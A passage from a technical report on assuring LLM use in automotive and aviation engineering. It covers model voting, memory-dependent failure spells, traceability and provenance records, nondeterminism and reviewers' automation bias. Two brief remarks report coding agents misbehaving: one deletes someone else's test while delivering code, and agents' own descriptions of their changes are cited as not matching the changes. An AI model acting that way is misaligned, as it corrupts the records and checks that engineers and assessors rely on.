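The test-count formula assumes that tasks are independent, and an experiment with several LLMs shows how important this assumption is. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked in *More Agents, More Reliable?* whether a vote among three models is more reliable than a single model. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model read official web pages about nine chemical substances and listed the hazard statements for each. Each model read every page ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, Gemini made 7 in 87, and Qwen made 30 in 90.

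Tunctürk and colleagues used HIP-LLM to estimate a range for each model's failure probability and then combined the ranges. If v is the probability that the voting software itself fails and m is the probability that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)m

The vote's calculated failure probability can't be lower than v, the failure probability of the voting software, however many models take part. With v at 0.1%, the calculated failure probability was between 3.6% and 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, as the actual vote failed only once in 90 runs. It failed because a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a statement. Voting protected the system from its weakest model, but it was not clearly more reliable than the best one. If the voting software failed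 5% of the time, the vote would be hardly better than Gemini alone.

A model that reads a page correctly once will probably do so again, so GPT-5-mini's 90 successes are weaker evidence than 90 independent successes would be. By the test-count formula, 90 independent successes would put its failure probability below 3.3% at 95% confidence, while nine successes on nine independent pages would only put it below 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the upper end of GPT-5-mini's range rose from 3.6% to 34%, and the data no longer showed a difference between the model and the vote.

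A carmaker could easily make the same mistake by generating 3,000 scenarios from three regulations, since it would learn a lot about the model's reliability on those three but very little about its reliability on a fourth.

### Agents with memory

HIP-LLM applies only to tasks that each start in a fresh session. An agent that works on a project for days keeps its earlier messages and files, so one misread requirement can affect everything that follows.

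Daniels and Tudor describe how ordinary software can pass a long test and then fail because of what it holds in memory. One program counts its own runs and can store numbers up to 65,535. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. An agent might likewise handle a hundred requirements correctly and then drop the first few because its notes have become too long.

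Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) extend HIP-LLM to such sessions in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of benchmark tasks in one continuous conversation for each domain. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a session is always in one of a few unseen states, each with its own success rate, and may switch states between tasks. For Claude's reading tasks, they used three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. A session in the worst state had a 94% chance of staying there for the next task, so it would remain there for about 16 tasks on average. For both LLMs, the estimated chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure was about 13% to 15%.

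If failures come in spells like this, a few hundred successes may all belong to good spells, and a method that assumes independence will understate the uncertainty. But the experiment is weak evidence that such spells occur. The three-state model gave the results held back for checking only about 1.2 times the probability that a single-state model did. When the researchers shuffled the results, which should have removed any effect of memory, the uncertainty grew slightly instead of shrinking. In simulated data with no dependence, the hidden Markov model also produced an interval almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's, so part of the extra uncertainty comes from the method. The hidden Markov model did make better predictions than HIP-LLM in simulations with strong dependence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn against treating their sessions as evidence about real conversations.

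A simpler solution is to treat each session as one trial and clear the agent's memory afterwards. The test-count formula then works again, but with far fewer trials. If a team divides 3,000 tasks into 60 sessions of 50 and none contains a failure, it can conclude only that fewer than about 5% of sessions fail. The team also has to define a failed session. An agent may deliver the right code but delete someone else's test along the way, and Zhao notes that checking only the final result would miss such side effects.

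### Failures that nobody recognises

A test can only count the failures that somebody notices. If reviewers notice half of all failures at random, 3,000 tasks without a reported failure put the failure probability below one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, which is weaker but still usable. But if reviewers never notice one kind of failure, such as a missing clause, no number of tasks can set a limit on how often it occurs.

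Checkers can also report failures that didn't happen. Sion and April's best verifier produced false oracles at a rate of 0.7%. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers at that rate would report about 21 failures in 3,000 correct tasks. The coding results for HIP-LLM may have this problem. Four models of very different ability all scored between 44% and 47% on a set of basic Python problems, and giving one of them three attempts at each problem instead of one raised its score only from 47% to 49%. Either all four models failed these problems in the same way or, as seems more likely, the scoring rejected many correct programs.

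Tests against the requirements also miss mistakes in the requirements, like the dry-road assumption in the braking proof. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The software was waiting for both main landing gears to register the aircraft's weight, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor consider faulty requirements the main weakness in aviation software. When an LLM drafts the requirements, testers have to compare them with what the aircraft or car needs, and no program can make that comparison for 3,000 drafts.

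### What a new model does to the evidence

A failure-free record applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Suppose an LLM completes 2,900 tasks without a failure, the supplier replaces it with a new version, and that version completes another 100 without a failure. The results can't be combined into 3,000 successes for either version. The 100 tasks show only that the new version's failure probability is below about 3%, even if the old version's was close to one in 1,000.

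The new version is probably better on average, but average performance is a poor guide to rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that running the software for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident that even a small repair caused no new fault. A new LLM is a far larger change, and the system prompt, the search tool that supplies documents and the supplier's filters can also change, sometimes without notice.

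This makes it hard to gather evidence from ordinary use. A company that uses an LLM for 10,000 tasks a year needs almost four months to collect 3,000 results, and the supplier may have a new model by then. Collecting 300,000 results would take 30 years. Staying on one version postpones the problem. The company could also run every new version on a stored set of reference tasks, as in tool validation. It would need to keep some of the tasks secret from the people who write the prompts, and replace tasks from time to time, so that the set keeps representing future work.

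### A number or a process?

Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable for a plant's safety analysis to include failure rates for valves and sensors but not for software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, add that people can rarely be certain a safety claim is true, and want engineers to treat the remaining doubt formally. A probability seems an even more natural way to describe the reliability of an LLM, which can give different answers to the same prompt.

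Daniels and Tudor, on the other side, regard software failures as systematic and would control them through good requirements, rigorous development and formal proof. Their companies work on software safety, and one sells a formal verification tool, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But they can also point to aviation's good record. In nearly 30 years, no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

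Their main statistical objection is that a program's probability of success varies between runs, because the program has memory and its environment changes. They make an exception for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing. An LLM with fixed weights and a fresh session for each task is closer to that exception than most software is, so the objection is weaker for single tasks but very strong for agents.

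The case for relying on process also has a gap when it comes to LLMs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a good record should reassure someone who has no other evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, the probability that it will succeed in the next is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated probability of success is 11/12, so the chance of failure is one in twelve. Aviation has decades of experience with its methods, but no company has used an LLM in critical development long enough to have a comparable record.

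Engineers can resolve part of the disagreement by distinguishing how often an LLM writes a faulty program from how often an installed program fails. Suppose an LLM puts a serious error in one of every 1,000 braking programs it writes. If a faulty program is installed, the error is systematic and affects every car that runs it, so the LLM's error rate doesn't mean that one car in 1,000 will fail to brake. The rate helps engineers manage large numbers of drafts, compare models and decide how much checking to pay for. It can't justify installing a particular program without checking it, and for that decision Daniels and Tudor are right to emphasize requirements and proof.

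### Data that would settle it

The best evidence would be forecasts that can be checked against later results. Several companies could each choose a task that their engineers often give to an LLM, and log the requests for a few months to learn the operational profile. They would then fix the model version, test it on a random sample of requests, and publish an upper limit for its failure rate at 95% confidence. Over the following months, experts who didn't know the forecast would judge a large random sample of the LLM's actual work. If the method is sound, about 95 out of 100 such limits should hold. If only 80 did, the method's assumptions would be wrong in practice.

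The companies could test the effect of memory by giving an LLM the same kinds of task in random order, half in fresh sessions and half in long ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 tasks in each half, and more if tasks in the same session tend to fail together.

They would also have to repeat the forecasts each time the supplier released a new model. If the old version's failures predicted the new one's well, companies could reuse some of their evidence and test less. Otherwise, each new model would need its own 3,000 tasks before a company could again claim fewer than one failure in 1,000.

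## What traceability requires when a language model wrote the artefact

A carmaker that changes its LLM every few months will end up with a car whose requirements and code came from several models, some of which the supplier has since withdrawn. Nobody can test a withdrawn model, so engineers who find a suspicious requirement years later have to rely on what the team recorded at the time. Safety standards already require part of that record, the links needed for traceability. These standards predate engineers' use of LLMs and leave the rest of the record largely up to each company.

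### Links in both directions

In aircraft software, system requirements lead to high-level software requirements and then to low-level requirements, from which programmers write the source code. Engineers also link the requirements to test cases, the test cases to test procedures, and the procedures to results. DO-178C requires that engineers can follow the links in both directions, but it doesn't prescribe a format. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes in the current edition, gives the purpose of each link. Engineers can use the links from requirements to test cases to check that the tests cover every requirement, and the links from procedures to results to check that someone ran every test.

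ISO 26262 requires engineers to be able to trace each safety requirement to its source one level up, to the lower-level requirements or the part of the design that fulfil it, and to the specification for verifying it. *Traceability of Functional Safety Requirements in Automotive IP SoCs*, by Chonnad, Litovtchenko and Bhardwaj, quotes the clause. According to Electronic Design's *Making ISO 26262 Traceability Practical* (2022), assessors should consider whether a company traces requirements adequately, but the standard doesn't tell them how to judge.

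If an engineer starts from the requirement for a loaded car and finds no test, either nobody has tested it or somebody forgot to record the link. If she starts from a line of code that switches the braking function off on steep hills and finds no requirement, the line may be left over from an old version, or it may meet a real need that nobody wrote down. NASA's software handbook similarly describes gaps as signs that the code doesn't fulfil the design or has no basis in it. For some classes of software, NASA also requires links to hazards. In the braking project, these would show which requirements protect against a sudden stop on a motorway.

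Under DO-178C, a requirement that goes beyond anything in the level above is a derived requirement, and the team has to record why it exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. This rule is especially important when an LLM drafts requirements, because the model may add a detail that no source contains. If it writes that the braking request must follow within 100 milliseconds, and the regulation gives no such figure, that limit is a derived requirement. An engineer who doesn't notice will link the whole sentence to the regulation, and nobody will ask whether the figure is safe.

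Complete links don't prove that the requirements are right. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) describe drone software they developed to level B. They had already linked every high-level requirement to a system requirement when a formal check found a case in which the software detected a threat but started no manoeuvre. They rewrote two requirements and added two derived ones, with reasons.

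### Provenance without explanation

Trace links connect a requirement to its purpose and its consequences. A provenance record describes how people and tools made the requirement, including the model version, prompt, inputs, edits and reviewer. An explanation of the model's inner workings would show why its weights turned that prompt into that sentence. Nobody can yet explain a whole requirement in this way, but LLM-written work can still be traceable, because engineers have kept links and authorship records for decades without knowing what went on in the author's brain. If an assessor asks where the limit of 145 km/h came from, the useful answer is a clause in a regulation, whether a colleague or an LLM typed the number.

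Provenance records can help a team find requirements that trace links miss. Suppose the team discovers that the speeds in a track report came from a badly calibrated sensor. The LLM may have read the report while drafting forty requirements, although only three cite it. If the records list everything the LLM read, the team can find and recheck all forty.

### The record for one braking requirement

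A full record for a hypothetical requirement, BD-17, might look like the table below. The approved text sets the minimum time-to-collision threshold at v/(2a), with a = 6 m/s², when the car approaches a stopped vehicle at a speed v from 10 to 145 km/h.

| Field | Entry for BD-17 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5-2025-08-07, hosted by OpenAI | Finding other work by the same version |
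| Settings | Temperature 0, otherwise the default values | Judging how much the output could vary |
| Prompt | Full text of the company's standing instructions and the engineer's request | Checking whether the request was ambiguous or suggested an answer |
| Retrieved documents | The speed clause of Standard No. 127, with its date; page 4 of track report T-88; version of the search index | Finding work based on a faulty or outdated document |
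| Tool calls | Calculator: 22.2 / (2 × 8) = 1.39 seconds at 80 km/h | Repeating the calculation |
| Raw output | The complete draft, with a = 8 m/s² | Telling the LLM's mistakes from the engineer's |
| Human edits | A named engineer changed 8 to 6 to allow for wet roads, citing tyre test T-91 | Judging the reason for the change |
| Reviewer | A named test engineer who took no part in the drafting compared the speeds with the regulation and recalculated the threshold at 80 km/h as 1.9 seconds | Checking independence and what the review covered |
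| Approval | Name, date and baseline (the approved set of requirements it belongs to); status "design target, not yet verified" | Showing which text applies and how far to trust it |

If a team discards the raw output once it has the approved text, nobody can tell that the LLM proposed a value for dry roads, and the team can't count how often it makes this mistake. The version of the search index lets the team check whether the index contained the company's guideline on wet roads. If it didn't, the LLM could not have found the guideline, and other requirements from the same period may have the same gap.

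Existing review forms cover some of these fields. The one in Zrelli and colleagues' project includes the reviewer's name and role, whether the reviewer is also the author, the date and the baseline. The form's answer to whether the requirements are accurate and consistent is "true", but the comment beside it begins with "No" and refers to defects the team later corrected. A reader has to work out that the answer changed. A separate date for each answer would make this clear.

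Provenance records need little storage. If each takes 200 kilobytes, the records for 10,000 requirements take 2 gigabytes. The team also has to protect them from later changes, because a record that anyone could rewrite after an accident would be poor evidence. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case and observe that it relies critically on the integrity of the data items.

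### Formats for recording AI contributions

Several formats could hold part of the record for BD-17. Programmers who use the version-control system Git can add a line, called a trailer, to the description of a change to name the AI tool that helped. PROV, a general World Wide Web Consortium standard, links things to the activities that produced them and to the people or software responsible. C2PA, a standard for media files and documents, attaches a signed history to a file. For engineering models, Ji points to the metadata library of the modelling language SysML v2. The library has places to record reasons, assumptions and provenance, but tools don't have to support it.

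*Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes a database of aviation rules that the German Aerospace Center is building for use with AI. Each passage has an identifier, a reference to its document, chapter and page, and fields for whether a person has verified it, who did so and what they said.

| Format | Strength | Gap for BD-17 |
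|---|---|---|
| Git trailer | Easy to add and stays with the code change | No prompt, sources or raw output |
| PROV | Can describe a whole chain of work by people and software | No agreed fields for prompts or safety reviews |
| C2PA | The signature exposes later tampering | Applies to a file, while a file may contain hundreds of requirements |
| SysML v2 metadata | Belongs to a single element of the model | Optional, so it may be lost between tools |
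| Stoppa and colleagues' database | Identifies the exact passage and who checked it | Doesn't cover what the LLM did with the passage |

A company could keep the full record in its requirements database and put only the record's number in the Git trailer. Ordinary software should fill in the record, because an AI agent's account of its own work may be wrong. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that coding agents' descriptions of their changes don't always match the changes.

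### Why the same prompt can give a different requirement

An LLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score and usually chooses at random, with higher scores more likely to win. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the only plausible continuations are "at least", with a score of 2, and "more than", with a score of 1, and treat each as one token. At a temperature of 1, the LLM writes "at least" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

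An LLM's output often varies between runs even at a temperature of 0, which should make it repeatable. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1000 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1001 if it adds the two small numbers first. A server that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. The tiny difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the LLM picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

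The supplier may also change the hardware, the software or the hidden instructions. Banerjee and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-5 at a temperature of 0, but they warn that repeated runs may still differ, partly because suppliers don't fully disclose how their models change.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep the weights, software and hardware the same, process one request at a time, and use calculation routines that always add numbers in the same order. A company that uses a hosted model can keep only its own part of the process the same, such as the prompt, the documents and the calculator. Di Miscio and Saracino describe NVIDIA's requirements reviewer as a deterministic input and process with a non-deterministic AI output.

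How much repeatability matters depends on what the engineers want to know. If they want to know what the LLM wrote on a certain day, the stored output is better evidence than a rerun, which shows only what the LLM writes now. To find out whether BD-17 is right, they need the regulation, the tyre test and a calculation, but not the LLM. They do need reruns to find out how often the drafting process makes a certain mistake, because the stored record contains only one output for each prompt.

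Because an LLM's output varies, a team also has to keep the approved code itself under configuration control (the rules for identifying approved versions and managing changes to them). Programmers can keep their source code and recreate the executable program from it, because the same compiler with the same settings should produce an equivalent program. But if a team treats its prompts as the source and has an LLM rewrite the braking code for every release, each release may contain code that nobody has checked.

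A team that regenerates code from a prompt should control the prompt at least as strictly as the code. DO-178C corrected a similar weakness in the previous edition, which let teams control the low-level requirements for level C software less strictly than the code programmers wrote from them.

### When the model changes or disappears

Suppliers of hosted models withdraw old versions within a few years at most, while an aircraft type can stay in service for decades. Some suppliers offer a model name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change without the team doing anything. The team can prevent this by using and recording a dated version, and a contract can require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version.

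The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the change impact analysis that engineers should do when a company modifies approved aircraft software. They determine how far the change extends, what it affects and what they have to verify again. They then do that verification and summarise the results for the authority. The same method works for an LLM, although the answers depend on what has changed.

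| Change | What it affects | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model and the team adopts it | Future drafts and anything the team regenerates | Requalify the tool where necessary, and leave approved artefacts as they are |
| The supplier announces the old model's withdrawal | Investigations that need reruns | Finish open investigations and store repeated outputs for typical prompts |
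| The team learns that the old model often confused loaded and empty cars | Every artefact that this version helped to write | Find them through the provenance records and recheck the load conditions |
| The company replaces its search index | Drafts that depend on retrieved documents | Repeat stored searches and compare the results |
| The regulator changes the speed range | Every artefact with a link to that clause | Follow the trace links |

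NASA recommends trace links for cases like the last one. The other cases depend on provenance records.

When a supplier withdraws a model, the team should ask why. If the reason is a fault that could have affected the drafts, engineers should recheck the approved artefacts. Requiring them to recheck every approved artefact after each update would take a lot of their time and give them a reason to stay on old models.

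### Can an LLM recover missing links?

In many companies, traceability links are incomplete or out of date. Banerjee and colleagues add that AI-written code typically comes without links to the requirements or prompts behind it. They tested whether GPT-5 could recover these links in three Java projects, for tourism, healthcare and drones. The projects have 246 requirements or use cases and 526 code files in total. People had identified 987 true links among 46,822 possible pairs.

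In the baseline method, a search program picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to a requirement, and GPT-5 then judges each file separately. In the other methods, GPT-5 gets all the code at once. The table gives average precision (the share of suggested links that are correct) and average recall (the share of true links found).

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, then judge each file | 43.6% | 42.3% |
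| Read all the code | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Read all the code, with an instruction to prefer false links to missed ones | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Two agents argue for and against the links and a third decides, with the same instruction | 24.5% | 71.0% |

The search-based method could find at most about 60% of the true links on average, because the search excluded the other files before they reached GPT-5. Among the methods that read all the code, one line in the prompt raised recall by 30 percentage points and cut precision by more than half, which is a good reason to store the prompt with any links an LLM suggests.

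The method with the highest recall suggested 4,759 links, of which 788 were correct, and missed another 199 correct links. At two minutes each, an engineer would need about 160 hours to check the suggestions, compared with about 1,560 hours to check all possible pairs. This would save about 1,400 hours, provided the project can tolerate missing about one correct link in five.

An LLM probably can't be relied on to find every file that a safety-critical change affects. Suppose the regulator raises the limit of 145 km/h and five files depend on it. If the LLM has an 81% chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it will find all five only 35% of the time. The engineers may leave the old limit in any file it misses.

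A wrong link wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time if she rejects it, but can do more damage if she accepts it. The links might then show a test with an empty car as evidence for the requirement about loaded cars. Without the link, somebody would at least have noticed that the requirement had no test.

Some of GPT-5's mistakes came from misleading names and comments. In the tourism project, a file called Tourist.java contains a screen form, although its name suggests that it handles tourists' data. A comment badly translated from Italian describes the opposite of what a function does. An LLM that relies on comments can therefore miss the cases where links matter most, which are those where the code doesn't match its description.

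Newer models should do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. But these projects have been public for years, so GPT-5 may have seen the answers in training. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, tested eight older models on links between text documents, such as requirements and test cases. Unlike an earlier study, they kept the final test data separate from the data they used to improve the prompts, and they still recommend that people review the suggested links. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports how many of an LLM's top five suggestions were correct but gives no recall, because nobody had a complete list of the true links. A company with an old project would have the same problem, but it could estimate recall by having engineers find all the links for a small random sample of requirements without an LLM.

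Recording links during the work is better than recovering them later. *ReqToCode* (2026) observes that every recovery method operates after the fact, and proposes making the links part of the code's structure. When an LLM writes code for requirement BD-17, the prompt can include that number, so a program can store the link immediately. The link shows only which requirement the code was written for, and an engineer or a test still has to establish that the code meets it.

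Recorded links also make simple checks possible. *Ontology-Driven LLM Assistance for Task-Oriented Systems*, by Gauthier, Jenn and Conejo, describes an assistant that uses links to judge whether a task is complete, for example whether each stakeholder's need has led to a requirement. It also compares successive versions of the data and lists what engineers added, removed or changed. The assistant estimates completeness with an LLM, but an ordinary program could count the missing links more reliably.

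### Recording reasons when engineers decide

An engineer can follow a trace link to a number and still not learn why the team chose it. In Ji's sample model, a vehicle has to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. Ji sketches what the record may be missing. The 10 metres might have been a target that somebody proposed at an early design review, taken from a braking regulation's dry-road test. The poor road might have been a worst-case assumption in the safety case that nobody had yet turned into a friction value. With this information, an engineer would see at once that the distance and the road condition don't belong together.

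Ji argues that such information usually exists when engineers write a requirement, but stays in minutes and notes. Companies reconstruct the reasons later, for the certification review, when people may have forgotten them. An LLM-based modelling assistant could help by asking for the reason as soon as an engineer changes 8 to 6, and filing the answer with BD-17. This is one of the better arguments for using LLMs in modelling, since the engineer only has to write a sentence and a later colleague could be spared days of searching. Ji has no experiment showing that this works, and calls for trials. He also notes that the SysML v2 relation for stating that a design satisfies a requirement has no place to explain how.

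The argument is weaker when the LLM chose the value, because its stated reason may not be the actual one. Suppose the prompt contained an example with a threshold of 1.4 seconds, and the LLM copied it. If an engineer asks for a reason, the LLM may derive 1.4 seconds from a speed of 80 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s². The calculation is correct, but the LLM generates explanations like any other text, with no guarantee that they describe how it chose the value.

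An engineer can still check the calculation and use it to justify the threshold on a dry road, but should not use it to predict what the LLM will do next. If the LLM calculated its thresholds, it would write 2.5 seconds for 145 km/h, but if it copied the example, it might write 1.4 again. Engineers can test for copying by changing the example in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. The record should label the LLM's reason as a proposal and give the approving engineer's own reason separately, with a source.

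Ji also wants every AI contribution to stay marked as such until a named person has reviewed it. Otherwise, another LLM may later treat an unreviewed guess as fact and base further requirements on it.

### What an assessor would need to see

Under the FAA's guidance, a company should make any of the data behind its compliance available on request. As late as 2025, Stoppa and colleagues found no guidelines in European aviation for using AI in development that has to comply with certification rules. An assessor who has to decide what to ask for could reasonably want to see:

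- links in both directions for requirements and lines of code that the assessor picks
- the reason for each derived requirement, including details that an LLM added, and evidence that the safety engineers considered it
- complete provenance records for a sample of artefacts, with the raw output and the edits
- the stored, approved version of each artefact, and protection against unnoticed changes to the records
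- a change impact analysis for each change of model, prompt or search index.

If the assessor checks 59 randomly chosen links and finds them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the project's links are wrong. Missing links take more work to find, because the assessor has to choose some requirements and search the code and tests for links the team overlooked.

None of this requires rerunning the LLM or accessing its weights. The reviewer's name is the entry that deserves the most suspicion. It shows that someone approved BD-17, but the assessor also needs to know how likely that person was to notice a mistake.

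## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Most of the schemes described so far relax the other controls when a human reviews the LLM's output. In Otten and colleagues' framework, a use drops from fully automated to supervised if a person monitors the output. Under ISO 26262, a team that trusts its reviewers to catch the LLM's errors can claim TD1 and skip tool qualification, and aviation has a similar exemption for output that people fully verify. None of these schemes sets a minimum detection rate for reviewers.

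### How many errors get through

The expected number of errors that escape review is

escaped errors = N × e × m

where N is the number of items the LLM drafts, e is the share of items with a serious error, and m is the share of those errors that reviewers miss. In an invented example, a carmaker's LLMs draft 20,000 requirements, test scenarios and other items a year. One in 200 contains a serious error, which makes 100 errors. Reviewers miss one in ten, so ten escape. The table changes these invented figures.

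| Case | Items | Serious errors | Share missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 10% | 10 |
| Twice the use | 40,000 | 1 in 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Better model | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2 |
| Weaker review | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 60% | 60 |
| Better model and weaker review | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 |

The last row matters because the factors can affect one another. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. If a better model makes reviewers careless enough, the company gains no safety from it.

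### Automation bias before LLMs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An engineer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong braking threshold from an LLM, and an error of omission by not noticing that the LLM has left out the loaded car.

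According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both novices and experts, and found that training alone doesn't prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

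*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that found none all tested specialists on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Three of the nine also tested specialists on realistic tasks, but found much weaker evidence of bias. Engineers who know the braking function may therefore do better than the classic experiments suggest, although an LLM's output is harder to check than a warning light.

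### Experiments with LLM output

The most informative recent experiment is by Dissanayake and colleagues, who ran it after their interviews. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and in the other two passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

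The reviewers found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they missed something. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of that difference is probably repair time, so it doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects.

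Detection varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a company that gives a single detection rate for its reviewers has to say which errors it covers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants' alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

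An engineer at a carmaker would know the product better than these participants knew their tasks. But the participants, who received faulty code from the agent in four of six tasks, had much more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one serious error in 200 items.

An LLM can also assist the reviewer instead of writing the artefact, as NVIDIA's requirements reviewer does. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students look for problems such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers in the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. With ChatGPT, the students' average detection score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 8% lower, and they did not save significant time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the lower score could be due to chance. Students who began without ChatGPT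 also improved more between sessions, by about 12% compared with 7%. This is a reason to let new engineers learn to inspect requirements before giving them an assistant.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more trivial problems, but the GPT-4 review had little effect on how many severe ones they found and didn't save time. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably flag more of the severe problems. Concentrating on the lines it mentioned would then do less harm, but developers would still leave the problems it missed unexamined.

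*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an LLM. The label increased the time they spent looking at complex code by up to 60%, but their eye movements suggested that they didn't read it more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many faults they found, so the extra time may or may not have been useful.

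### Fluency, time pressure and volume

A sensible explanation can make a wrong answer hard to reject. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to judge an LLM's answers to reasoning questions. In seven of the 15 answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. The estimated chance of rejecting a wrong answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. These differences may reflect the particular questions more than length, because there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths. The low rates overall are better evidence that reviewers miss errors, although none of the questions concerned engineering.

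The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reviews earlier findings and suggests that time pressure's effect on automation bias depends on the task. The volume of items to review may do more harm than a deadline for any one item, because it changes how many items people review at all.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

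Suppose the carmaker's review coverage fell in the same way, while its reviewers still missed only one in ten errors in the items they examined. At 89% coverage, about 20 of the 100 serious errors would escape, including 11 in items nobody reviewed. At 68%, about 39 would escape. Automated checks might catch some of these. At the software company, the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault, and a rare braking fault could remain for years. He and colleagues also treat this measure as incomplete.

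Models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company with few reviewers should therefore compare models by how much review they need as well as by their error rates.

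### Hazard analysis as a test case

Hazard analysis is hard to review because its worst errors are omissions, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong to compare the engineers' list with. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from earlier studies of LLMs on this work. In one, 64% of the responses contained useful information. In another, four LLMs produced scenarios for the HAZOP method, and only 19% to 37% were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT proposed.

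These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and some other studies were more favourable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on real examples of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). However, accuracy on the entries an LLM produces doesn't show how many hazards it left out.

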